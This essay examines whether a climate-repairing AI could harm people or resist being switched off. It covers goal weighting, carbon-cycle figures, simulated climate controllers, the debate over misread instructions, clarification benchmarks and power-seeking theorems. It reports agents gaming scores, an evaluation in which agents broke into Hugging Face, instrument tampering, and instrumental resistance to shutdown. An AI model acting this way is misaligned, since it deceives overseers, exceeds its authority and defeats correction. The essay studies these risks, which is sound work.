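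In the proof, welfare rises at each step as long as the robot does not change the world faster than the human can react and does not obstruct her revisions. The first condition matches Wiener's warning about machines that act too fast to interrupt. For a climate machine, though, slow effects may be as much of a problem as fast ones, because some effects of a climate policy take decades to appear and the human can react only to what she can see.

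### Three invented climate plans

A small example shows how an omission changes a decision, and how large a correction it takes to change it back. All the numbers are invented. A machine compares three plans and gives each a carbon score from 0 to 100, where a higher score means less carbon dioxide. Each plan also has a welfare score from 0 to 100, where 0 means that nobody is left. The machine adds them up with a weight *w* on welfare:

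total = carbon + *w* × welfare

| Plan (invented numbers) | Carbon | Welfare | Total if *w* = 0 | Total if *w* = 0.25 | Total if *w* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all people | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ban fossil fuels overnight | 90 | 10 | 90 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Replace fossil fuels over thirty years | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 120 |

With no weight on welfare, the machine removes everyone. It chooses the gradual plan only when 60 + 80*w* exceeds 100, which requires a welfare weight *w* above 0.5. At a weight of 0.25, the objective includes human welfare, but the machine still removes everyone. The goal has to give welfare enough weight relative to carbon, and the operators may not know in advance how much is enough.

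They could try to avoid the problem by making extinction count for much more, scoring it at −1,000 instead of 0. The plan to remove everyone then loses its lead at a weight of only about 0.01. But the lead passes to the second-worst outcome, the overnight ban, which leaves people alive at a welfare of 10 and stays in front until the weight reaches about 0.43.

A minimum works better here. If the machine must reject any plan with a welfare score below 50, only the gradual plan remains, whatever the weight. But this protects people only as far as the score measures their welfare, and the score is a proxy.

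Suppose the machine measures welfare by asking people how content they are. It then finds a fourth plan that keeps everyone content and childless, much as the robots do in *Teens in the Universe*. This plan scores 95 on carbon and 100 on welfare, so it beats the gradual plan at every weight and easily passes the minimum. A machine is much more likely to find such a plan if it searches through millions of options than if it considers only a few ordinary ones. In this way, greater ability makes a bad measure more dangerous. Today's AI systems already show a small version of this problem, called reward hacking, when they score well on a task without doing it as intended.

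### The carbon arithmetic

The example gave the plan to remove everyone a perfect carbon score. The real atmosphere would be less obliging.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in 2026, and 43.3 billion tonnes including land-use changes such as deforestation. *Global carbon budget*, a summary of the same research by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, projects that the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, up 2.2 from the year before and 54 per cent above the preindustrial level. That implies a preindustrial level of about 278 parts per million, so Russell's machine would have to lower the concentration by about 150 parts per million to return to it.

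If people vanished, nearly all of the 43.3 billion tonnes of yearly carbon dioxide emissions would stop, while land and ocean would go on absorbing the gas for a while. According to CSIRO, they absorbed 49 per cent of human emissions over the past decade. At the 2026 emissions rate, that is about 21 billion tonnes a year, or 2.7 parts per million. At that speed they would close the gap in roughly 55 years, and a machine could wait that long.

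This calculation is wrong because uptake slows as the air, land and ocean approach a new balance. Seawater also becomes less able to absorb carbon dioxide as it grows more acidic. The new balance leaves more of the gas in the air than there was before anyone burned coal. *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) criticises an older form of the calculation, which divided the excess carbon in the air by the current rate of uptake and arrived at a lifetime of 50 to 100 years.

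Climate scientists have simulated a sudden stop in emissions, though not with this scenario in mind. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared 18 climate models in a project known as ZECMIP. In the main experiment, the concentration of carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year until people have emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon (about 3,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), and then emissions drop to zero. Fifty years later, the concentration has fallen by 52 to 91 parts per million, depending on the model, with an average of 76.

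Subtracting those amounts from the 2026 concentration would leave between 337 and 376 parts per million after half a century, so the machine would be well short of its target even in the most favourable model. This rough estimate probably overstates the fall in one respect, because the experiment starts from higher total emissions than the 750 billion tonnes that the researchers associate with about 1.5°C of warming, and a larger excess falls faster. On the other hand, land use in the models is fixed at its preindustrial state, so they omit the extra carbon that forests would absorb as they grew back on abandoned farms.

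Progress would slow further after the first half-century. In the models that Archer and colleagues compared, 20 to 35 per cent of the released carbon dioxide stays in the air after the air and ocean have come into balance, which takes 200 to 2,000 years. The share is 20 per cent for a release of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and 35 per cent for 5,000 billion, roughly all the fossil fuel there is. Reactions with calcium carbonate, much of it on the sea floor, then remove more of the gas over 3,000 to 7,000 years, and the weathering of rocks on land removes the rest over hundreds of thousands of years. Archer and colleagues cite a 1977 estimate that the concentration would take at least 10,000 years to return to its preindustrial level.

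The geological record supports the long timescale. About 55 million years ago, an abrupt release of carbon warmed the planet, which took roughly 150,000 years to recover.

The disappearance of people would not cool the planet much either. In the ZECMIP experiment, the planet's average temperature fifty years after CO2 emissions stopped had changed by between −0.36°C and +0.29°C, with an average close to zero. The falling CO2 concentration cools the surface, but this is roughly offset because the ocean, which had been absorbing much of the extra heat, absorbs less and less of it.

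The planet might even get warmer at first. The experiment covers only carbon dioxide, but people also emit aerosols, fine particles that on balance cool the planet and soon fall out of the air. MacDougall and colleagues describe earlier work on ending all emissions at once, in which the loss of aerosols causes initial warming, followed by slower cooling.

To bring carbon dioxide down to 280 parts per million within a century or two, a machine would have to take it out of the air. That means removing nearly 1,200 billion tonnes, or about 27 years of emissions at the 2026 rate, plus more because the ocean and land would release part of what they had absorbed. People would add another 43 billion tonnes each year. Killing them would not remove the carbon dioxide already in the air, and a machine that could remove it much faster than people emit it could reach the target with everybody still alive.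 Such a machine could presumably also build enough clean power stations to cut emissions.

The version in which people gradually have fewer children does even worse, because a shrinking population would go on emitting for generations.

The logic of Russell's example therefore suits a goal of zero human carbon dioxide emissions much better than a goal of 280 parts per million in the air. Removing people meets the emissions goal almost exactly, and at once. That goal is also closer to what governments promise, since they set targets for emissions and rarely for concentration. Their usual target, "net zero", allows some emissions as long as people remove an equal amount, but like the 280 target, it includes no requirement that people survive.

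### Climate controllers in models

Although no machine runs the real climate, researchers have let programs steer simulated ones, and to do this they had to write down objectives.

The Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS) is a group of simulations of solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight. As greenhouse gases keep rising, a control program injects sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective particles, into the stratosphere at four latitudes, two on each side of the equator. The program regularly compares three temperature measures with their targets and adjusts the injections: the average for the planet, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. It is closer to a thermostat than to an AI because it does not look for new ways to cool the planet.

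The controller kept temperatures close to their targets, but it did not manage rainfall, and average global rainfall declined. Sunlight drives evaporation, so a planet cooled by dimming sunlight has a weaker water cycle than one that is equally cool because it has less carbon dioxide. Someone who had asked only for the old temperatures would have got them, but with a different pattern of rain.

The lost rain is a side effect, unlike the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In the theorem, the robot reduces the features its goal omits because doing so frees resources it can use toward that goal. Drier weather did not help the controller meet its goal, so it had no reason to reduce rainfall further, and the change stayed in proportion to the cooling. Much of the harm expected from a badly specified climate goal may be of this milder kind, though it could still be serious for people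 who depend on the rain.

Strnad and colleagues went further and let a program find its own policy. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward which ones work best in the long run. A neural network estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. The researchers, most of them at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, trained the agent on two simplified models that combine the climate with human society. Training took an hour or two on an ordinary laptop.

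The smaller model has only three quantities: the extra carbon in the air, the world's economic output, and a stock of knowledge about renewable energy, which grows as people use renewables. The agent has to keep the extra carbon below 345 billion tonnes and output above 40 trillion dollars a year. At each step it can halve the economy's basic growth rate, use taxes or subsidies to make renewables cheaper relative to fossil fuels, do both, or do neither.

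Strnad and colleagues tried two rewards. One gave the agent a point for every step it spent within the limits, and the other gave it a larger reward the further it stayed from those limits.

With the distance reward, a fully trained agent always reached a future in which the extra carbon disappears while output and renewable knowledge keep growing. With the simple survival reward, it sometimes did the same. At other times it settled close to the limits, in an economy that ran on fossil fuels and had lost its knowledge of renewables. There it had to keep intervening to avoid crossing a limit, and it could no longer reach the better future. The survival reward did not penalize this outcome, because a step near a limit earned the same point as a step at a safe distance. The designers presumably saw a difference between the two futures, but this reward did not reflect it. This is a very small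 example of an underspecified climate goal, and fixing it did not require a longer list of protected things, since the distance reward covered the same two limits and measured them better.

The agent also found routes to a safe future that an earlier study, using another method, had deemed impossible. Its success depended heavily on timing. It had to slow growth and support renewables together at first, then support renewables alone before output fell too low. If the agent had built up enough renewable knowledge by the time it switched, the economy went on to the green future; otherwise it slid towards the fossil one.

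The larger model has seven quantities, including population. The lower limit is now on consumption per person, at 7,850 dollars a year, and the agent can subsidise renewables, tax carbon and protect nature. A successful agent protected nature throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time. It introduced the carbon tax only later, because an immediate tax would have pushed consumption below the limit, and dropped it once renewables were well established.

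Before it learned this, the agent often did nothing between years 20 and 60. The simulated world stayed within its limits for decades, then exceeded the carbon limit after more than a century. A supervisor checking at year 60 would have found every measure within its limit. This is a problem for the remedy of regular human revision, which depends on people seeing the damage while they can still correct it.

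The experiments are a long way from a controller for the real Earth. Random errors in the agent's measurements badly hurt its performance in the larger model. Success there also declined after very long training, perhaps because the agent's memory had filled with the uneventful later years of good runs and lost the early years, when the important decisions are made. Strnad and colleagues say they are mostly interested in the policies the agent discovers, not in letting it make real decisions, so they did not need to ask who would be allowed to run it.

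Their larger model contains an undeveloped form of Russell's scenario. The lower limit applies to consumption per person, and no part of the reward is based on the number of people. Energy use and economic output both grow with population to the power of 0.4, which is less than proportionally. If half the people disappeared and everything else stayed the same, fossil fuel use would fall by about 24 per cent and consumption per person would rise by about 52 per cent. Both changes would help the agent stay within its limits. The agent never tried to reduce the population, because its designers had given it only taxes, subsidies and nature protection to work with.

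## Whether a highly capable system would misread its instructions

Critics who find the climate scenario absurd usually attack the assumption that the machine would ignore what its operators meant. The agent that Strnad and colleagues trained could not have known that its designers wanted people to stay alive. But a machine able to outwit governments and take over the world's power stations would know a great deal about people, and the critics see no reason why it would not use that knowledge to interpret its instructions.

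### The critics' case

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker describes several versions of the story. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, an AI asked to maximise human happiness puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require people foolish enough to hand over control without testing, and a machine that is brilliant enough to rewire human brains but makes elementary mistakes about a simple request.

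He argues that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra component that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of working out what a speaker means in context. Anyone who asks for a steady water level also wants the town to stay dry, and in his view a machine that couldn't see this would be missing part of its intelligence.

To get rid of billions of people against their will, the machine in Russell's climate story has to predict what governments will notice, what the public will believe and which explanations will reassure them. Those predictions require a detailed understanding of what people want. Interpreting an order to restore the old concentration of carbon dioxide takes the same skill but is far easier, so a machine that misinterpreted the order would probably also fail to get rid of the people.

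The objection is older than Pinker's essay. Yudkowsky had asked whether an AI that learned to recognise happiness from smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, whose ideas Yudkowsky was criticising, replied in 2006 that such an AI would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and argued that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people.

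The most detailed version is Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is the AI that puts people on the drip. Loosemore argues that such a machine would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts fit the world imperfectly, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut some searches short. If its programmers told it that they hadn't intended the drip, a sensible reasoner would take this as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. The nanny carries on, so it must be treating its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks that no coherent machine that knows it makes mistakes could act on this doctrine. It would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safer.

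Loosemore traced the disaster stories to the assumption that an AI stores its knowledge as explicit statements and its goals as a written list. He preferred designs in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that no single line of code can determine the result. He pointed out that nobody had built a machine of the first kind with anything like human ability, whereas the world's population of about seven billion people were all systems of the second kind.

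Later developments support this part of his paper. Language models are neural networks, which are much closer to the design he preferred, and nobody writes a list of goals into them. But their developers train them with explicit scores, so a single formula can still shape how a network behaves, even if the finished network contains no written goal.

### Knowing what people want

Defenders of the story reply that the AI need not misunderstand anything. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, makes this argument in his essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In his scenario, programmers write a goal into an early and fairly simple AI when they only partly understand their own values. The AI later becomes capable enough to understand those values completely. It could then work out that its programmers would have preferred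 a different goal, but it keeps pursuing the one they wrote.

The slogan is easy to misread. Matthew Barnett, a critic of MIRI's position, stresses in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that Bensinger's genie does not disobey. It cares too much about its goal and is indifferent to the intention behind it. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda compared this to evolution. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction do not suddenly find contraceptives abhorrent, because they can understand that "purpose" without wanting to serve it.

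Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, answers Brooks along the same lines. He argues that if the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, as Brooks supposes, those problems must involve things people value that the goal left out. The machine may be well aware of the trouble it is causing, but its objective gives it no reason to avoid that trouble. Russell calls such behaviour inevitable, which is true only of a machine that pursues a fixed and incomplete objective. He and Brooks disagree less than it seems, because Russell's argument doesn't require the machine to be ignorant of the harm, which is the possibility Brooks denies.

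Both replies depend on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent seeks for its own sake. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17. He traces the idea to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, and adds that engineers take it for granted because reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal.

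Pinker accepts most of this. Earlier in the same essay, he argues against the idea that clever robots would want to enslave their makers, because goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and being smart is different from wanting something. If so, a clever machine will not automatically want what its makers want either. His point about the brilliant blunderer still holds in a narrower form. If a machine's goal is to carry out a request as the speaker meant it, greater intelligence should make it better at doing so.

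Loosemore's argument has the same difficulty. The programmers' protest is good evidence that they did not intend the dopamine drip, but it shows that the nanny made a mistake only if the nanny was trying to do what they intended. A machine whose goal is a certain level of dopamine can doubt its own reasoning, but its doubts will be about whether the drip produces that level. Loosemore treats a conflict with the programmers' intentions as an obvious case of faulty reasoning, but his opponents deny that it is one.

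Loosemore is more convincing on safeguards. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they wanted. He worried that an AI set to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might find it easiest to rewire their brains. Loosemore objected that an AI with a duty to check its plans before acting would break that duty if it did the rewiring first. His objection holds if the check is a rule about which actions the AI may take, but not if approval is just another quantity to maximise. "Get permission before any large change" is therefore a much better instruction for a climate AI than "maximise public approval".

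The orthogonality thesis is also too weak to support the story, because it covers only which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, not which ones a given method of building AI tends to produce. Developers who train a system on human writing and then reward it for being helpful are not choosing its goals at random.

### Orders in ordinary language

Much of this dispute concerned machines whose programmers write a goal into them directly. When someone types "improve the climate" into a language model, the sentence is an input rather than a final goal in Bostrom's sense. What the system does with it depends on the tendencies it acquired in training.

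If training has produced a strong tendency to do what the user means, better comprehension makes the system safer, and Pinker is right about it. But a system trained into doing whatever earns a high rating will use the instruction to predict what the raters will like, and better comprehension will make it better at pleasing them. The two systems behave alike as long as the raters can tell good work from bad.

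Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had weakened the old worry. He distinguished orders whose wording fails to capture what the person wants from well-worded orders that the recipient does not wish to follow. He granted that MIRI's researchers never claimed a superintelligence would be unable to understand people. But he said they had treated the problem of wording as hard in its own right, because they doubted that anyone could write down a function that scores outcomes roughly as people would.

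One of his examples is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines a device called the Outcome Pump that makes whatever future its user describes more likely. A user whose mother is in a burning building asks for her to be further from its centre, and the device can grant this by throwing her out of the building. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it steers away from any future in which the user presses it. This safeguard fails if a burning beam kills the user before he reaches the button.

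In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares retold the Mickey Mouse version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom causes a flood, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that was new when Barnett wrote, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Unlike the broom, it generally did what users intended, even when their words literally meant something else. Barnett proposed that developers could ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the missing function. He expected this to work about as well as human judgement, and did not expect near-future models to flood the room as the broom did. He concluded that alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what people want, was probably easier than MIRI had thought, but he did not claim that anyone had solved it.

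Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting a value into the system's preferences, while getting it into the system's predictions was easy in theory. He argued that the complexity of human wishes still matters because a complicated target is harder to install by an imperfect method. Another commenter said that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would call that progress. Others thought the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone would be slower than the machine and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine's own thinking.

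A commenter named Vojta Kovarik conceded that current models do care about people's preferences, but wrote that what matters is whether much more powerful models would do so robustly, including when they pursue those preferences far harder. In Bostrom's example of how this could fail, an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy behaves well as long as good work is the only way to please him. Once it can implant electrodes in his brain, doing so becomes a better way to achieve the same goal.

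Barnett seems right about literal reading. A system that took an order to repair the climate as permission for mass murder, because nobody had mentioned murder, would understand people less well than a chatbot did in 2023. His proposal for the missing function is more doubtful. A judge as good as an ordinary person will still be wrong about some plans, and a search through enough plans will tend to find those. The judge might approve the plan for a content and childless population if the description emphasized the contentment.

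How good the judge has to be therefore depends on how hard the machine optimizes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that this leaves a good deal of room for error, because people don't need to build machines whose own long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the limit. A machine that follows instructions in safe ways can have imperfect motives without doing great harm. A system that drafts a thirty-year energy plan and then stops could fit this description, but the one in the story could not, because it runs the world until carbon dioxide falls to 280 parts per million.

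### Whether agents ask

A system that understands people well can still guess wrong when an instruction leaves something unspecified. Russell proposes building machines that ask what was meant, as a good assistant would. Simple arithmetic shows when asking is worthwhile.

Suppose that an agent's best reading of an order is right with probability *p*. Acting on the right reading is worth 1, and acting on a wrong one does harm *h*. A question costs *c* in time and annoyance and always brings out the right reading. Asking is the better choice if

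*c* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *h*).

If the agent is 90 per cent sure and a wrong reading only wastes the attempt (*h* = 0), a question is worth asking only if asking it loses less than a tenth of the task's value. If a wrong reading does a thousand times more harm than the task is worth, the agent should be willing to give up the task's full value for an answer even when it is 99.9 per cent sure. By this measure, almost any question about the climate of a whole planet is worth asking. But the agent will weigh that harm only if its objective counts it. If it was trained on exercises where a wrong answer simply scores zero, it formed its habits with *h* at 0.

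Tests suggest that agents ask users for missing information too rarely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks in a simulated company, removed some of the necessary information and provided a tool for asking the user questions. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that did ask put their first question, on average, 43 and 50 per cent of the way through their work.

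All three models have newer successors, so the exact rates will be out of date. It may matter more that the questions came late. An office agent that asks halfway through a task has usually lost only some time, but *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that premature actions can also be irreversible. In Russell's ocean project, halfway through would be too late for a climate agent to ask about the oxygen.

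*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which other researchers found much the same habit. One test found an "under-clarification bias" in ten language models, and the bias got worse as conversations went on. In another, when instructions left out a detail that a software tool required, agents tended to make it up.

The most informative test for the climate story is *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which separates the different things an instruction can leave out. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a directory or transcribing a recording. Each task had one complete version and six defective ones, in which the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent might do were either ambiguous or missing. *AM-Bench* tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, each in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its information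 and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs, including repeats.

When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points compared with the full instructions, partly because some agents paused to ask a question, which the experimenters left unanswered. Unclear background information mostly made the agents use more computation. When the limits were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept within the limits fell by 73 points.

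The 73 points overstate the agents' fault. In half of the versions with unclear limits, Huang and colleagues scored the agents against a rule that nobody had stated. An agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen, although it might sometimes guess that protected information is off limits. The number is therefore a poor measure of comprehension, but the test is a fairly good small model of the climate machine, because that machine's operators also leave their limits unstated and still expect it to respect them.

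Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answering the agents' questions might have helped. For each run in which an agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents complete some of the unfinished work, but most of the broken limits would still have been broken. Presumably an agent without a clear goal gets stuck and notices that something is missing, but it can keep working without noticing that a limit was left out.

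The rate of asking questions varied more between harnesses (the software around a model) than between models. This counts somewhat against Pinker's view that good judgement about an order comes with intelligence.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling a model to ask clarifying questions is not enough to fix this. Models with such a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. They instead trained models with two rewards. The first was for questions whose answers made the correct solution more likely, as judged by a second, unchanging model. The other depended on whether the request was ambiguous, so that the model learned when to ask and when to answer.

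Training can also reduce the number of questions a user has to answer. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to question a simulated user before starting a software task matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

So developers seem able to reduce the reluctance to ask, at least for ordinary work. But the method of Li and colleagues needs example requests already labelled as clear or ambiguous, together with correct answers. No such answers exist for repairing a planet's climate, and the most dangerous gap in a climate order may be one that the people who gave it have not noticed either.

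### Understanding the task and gaming the score

Reward hacking is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. An agent that looks for a way to score well without doing its task has in some sense distinguished the task from the score. If it had confused the two, it would have no reason to look for the scoring program.

Models now cheat often enough to interfere with measurements of what they can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR calculated the estimate with and without the runs in which the model had cheated, and did not consider the results robust. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's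 ability, because it might have completed the task without cheating.

A much more serious case followed when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests that same summer.

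METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the answers. Judgements about motive are uncertain, even when they are about people. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so breaking into computers was the kind of work they had been assigned, though breaking into another company's computers was not part of the assignment.

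The motive may also have been more innocent. An agent that doesn't know what counts as success has a good reason to find out, and one that looked for the scoring program may have wanted the information that other agents get by asking a question. Even then, the agents were looking for what the scorer would reward. They could have asked the people who ran the test what they wanted, and those people would surely have told them to leave Hugging Face alone.

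The agents of 2026 mostly interpret instructions as people intend, and none of this evidence supports the scenario Pinker ridicules, in which a brilliant system blunders by misreading them. In their documented failures, agents fill a gap without asking, cross a limit that nobody stated, or pursue a higher score even when that does not serve the task. Pinker's objection does not apply to the last of these, because more capable systems can do it more easily.

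A climate machine with the same faults would probably not conclude that its operators wanted to die. If its score depended on a reported carbon dioxide concentration of 280 parts per million, the easiest way to reach that number would be to tamper with the instruments that report it, so the machine would not necessarily start by reducing the population.

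## Why the machine would harm people or resist being switched off

A machine could falsify a carbon dioxide reading without killing anyone. But people would eventually notice that the weather did not match the instruments, and they would repair the instruments or switch the machine off. The machine would lose its score either way, so it would have a reason to stop them, even though its goal does not mention people.

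The direct motive in Russell's story is weak, because killing everyone would leave the carbon dioxide concentration well above 280 parts per million for thousands of years. If a climate machine had a good reason to harm people, it would more likely be that they could interfere with its work or were using land and electricity it needed.

### Instrumental goals

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) made the general argument using the example of a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. At a conference that year, he predicted that the robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (*AGI-08 Talk* transcript; Omohundro, 2009). It would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

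The argument applies to any system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A robot built to play chess can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. More computing power would help it play better, and it has no built-in reason to care who owns the computers it takes. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would play less chess if somebody reprogrammed it to play checkers.

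Omohundro did not expect simple barriers to work. If programmers gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build a second system that runs the changed code. He was more hopeful about preventing cheating. A robot that has to raise the number in its win counter can edit the counter, but he thought this problem would disappear if designers defined the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world. For a climate machine, that means a goal about the air itself rather than the instrument readings. The machine would then have no motive to tamper with the instruments, though it would still have a motive to stay on.

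In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to seek certain things because these would help them achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Information is often useful too, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for information about how their test was scored, which would help with almost any test.

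Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word for these tendencies, "drives", because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. He also added several qualifications. A program that can copy itself may not need to protect any particular computer, as long as some copy with the same goal survives. An agent with powerful competitors, or without easy ways to use new resources, may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. Even someone who knows that an agent has a reason to seek resources can't easily predict how it will get them.

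An AI's good behaviour may not last. Bostrom describes an AI that pleases its sponsor until it can implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people until it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the claim for simplified worlds. Each world has a finite number of states, and the agent moves between them by acting, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible.

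"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures power by how well an optimal agent would do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3, because the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. The second agent therefore has more power, whatever its goal.

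In this model, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Suppose there are four states in which the agent could remain for ever, including shutdown, and its only goal is to maximise its long-run average reward. If four different rewards are assigned to these states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the cases. In the other three quarters, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

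Turner and colleagues had proved only that the share was at least half for an example of this kind. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this lower bound to three quarters and showed that it grows with the number of alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of outcomes, so dying immediately is best for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

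The proof assumes an agent that acts perfectly in a finite world it can observe completely. It does not assume that the agent has a survival instinct. The result about shutdown applies to agents that care about the distant future. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold for imperfect agents too, but did not prove it.

The word "most" can mislead even more, because it counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, and people don't choose goals by shuffling. They could deliberately give a high reward to the state in which the machine has obeyed an order to shut down. The theorem would still be true, because their reward function would be in the minority. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice.

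Whether a real climate machine would resist shutdown depends on its actual goal. If its reward depends only on the state of the atmosphere, and it predicts that people would finish the work as well as it would, being switched off would not reduce that reward. It has a reason to resist if it predicts that they would do worse. It is quite likely to predict this if people built it because they were doing the work badly.

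Avoiding shutdown also does not necessarily mean harming people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking tends to disempower other agents. Their theory gives a small reason for restraint. An optimal robot in a room with a vase tends not to break it straight away, because a broken vase leaves the robot with fewer options. A machine that tended to keep its options open would have a similar reason not to kill people early, though that reason would be weak if they were about to switch it off.

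*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, uses a similar method but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices it would probably make. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general lean towards survival or acquiring resources, although either may also keep more choices open in a particular case.

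Gallow thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that power would be useful to a machine with the claim that the machine would try to get it. Being a billionaire would be useful, but most people do not try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Similarly, control of the world's power stations might be very useful to a climate machine without being worth the risk of seizing them. This seems right, and it makes the argument depend on how easily the machine could take control. Trying to seize power would usually be a bad plan for an office agent that people can easily stop, but the machine in the story already runs the power stations.

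### The objection from evolution

Pinker and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun think people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. People compete for status and power because they descend from creatures that did so successfully, and computers have no such ancestors. Pinker complains that these stories give machines a "parochial alpha-male psychology". LeCun sees no reason for an AI to have a self-preservation instinct or jealousy unless people build them in.

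Bostrom accepts much of this. He writes that even an alien would probably have some familiar motives, such as a concern for food or injury, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not have any of them.

Russell argues that a machine would avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct, because being off would make it fail at its objective. Self-preservation is therefore a subgoal of whatever objective people give it. He often uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with him, includes the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

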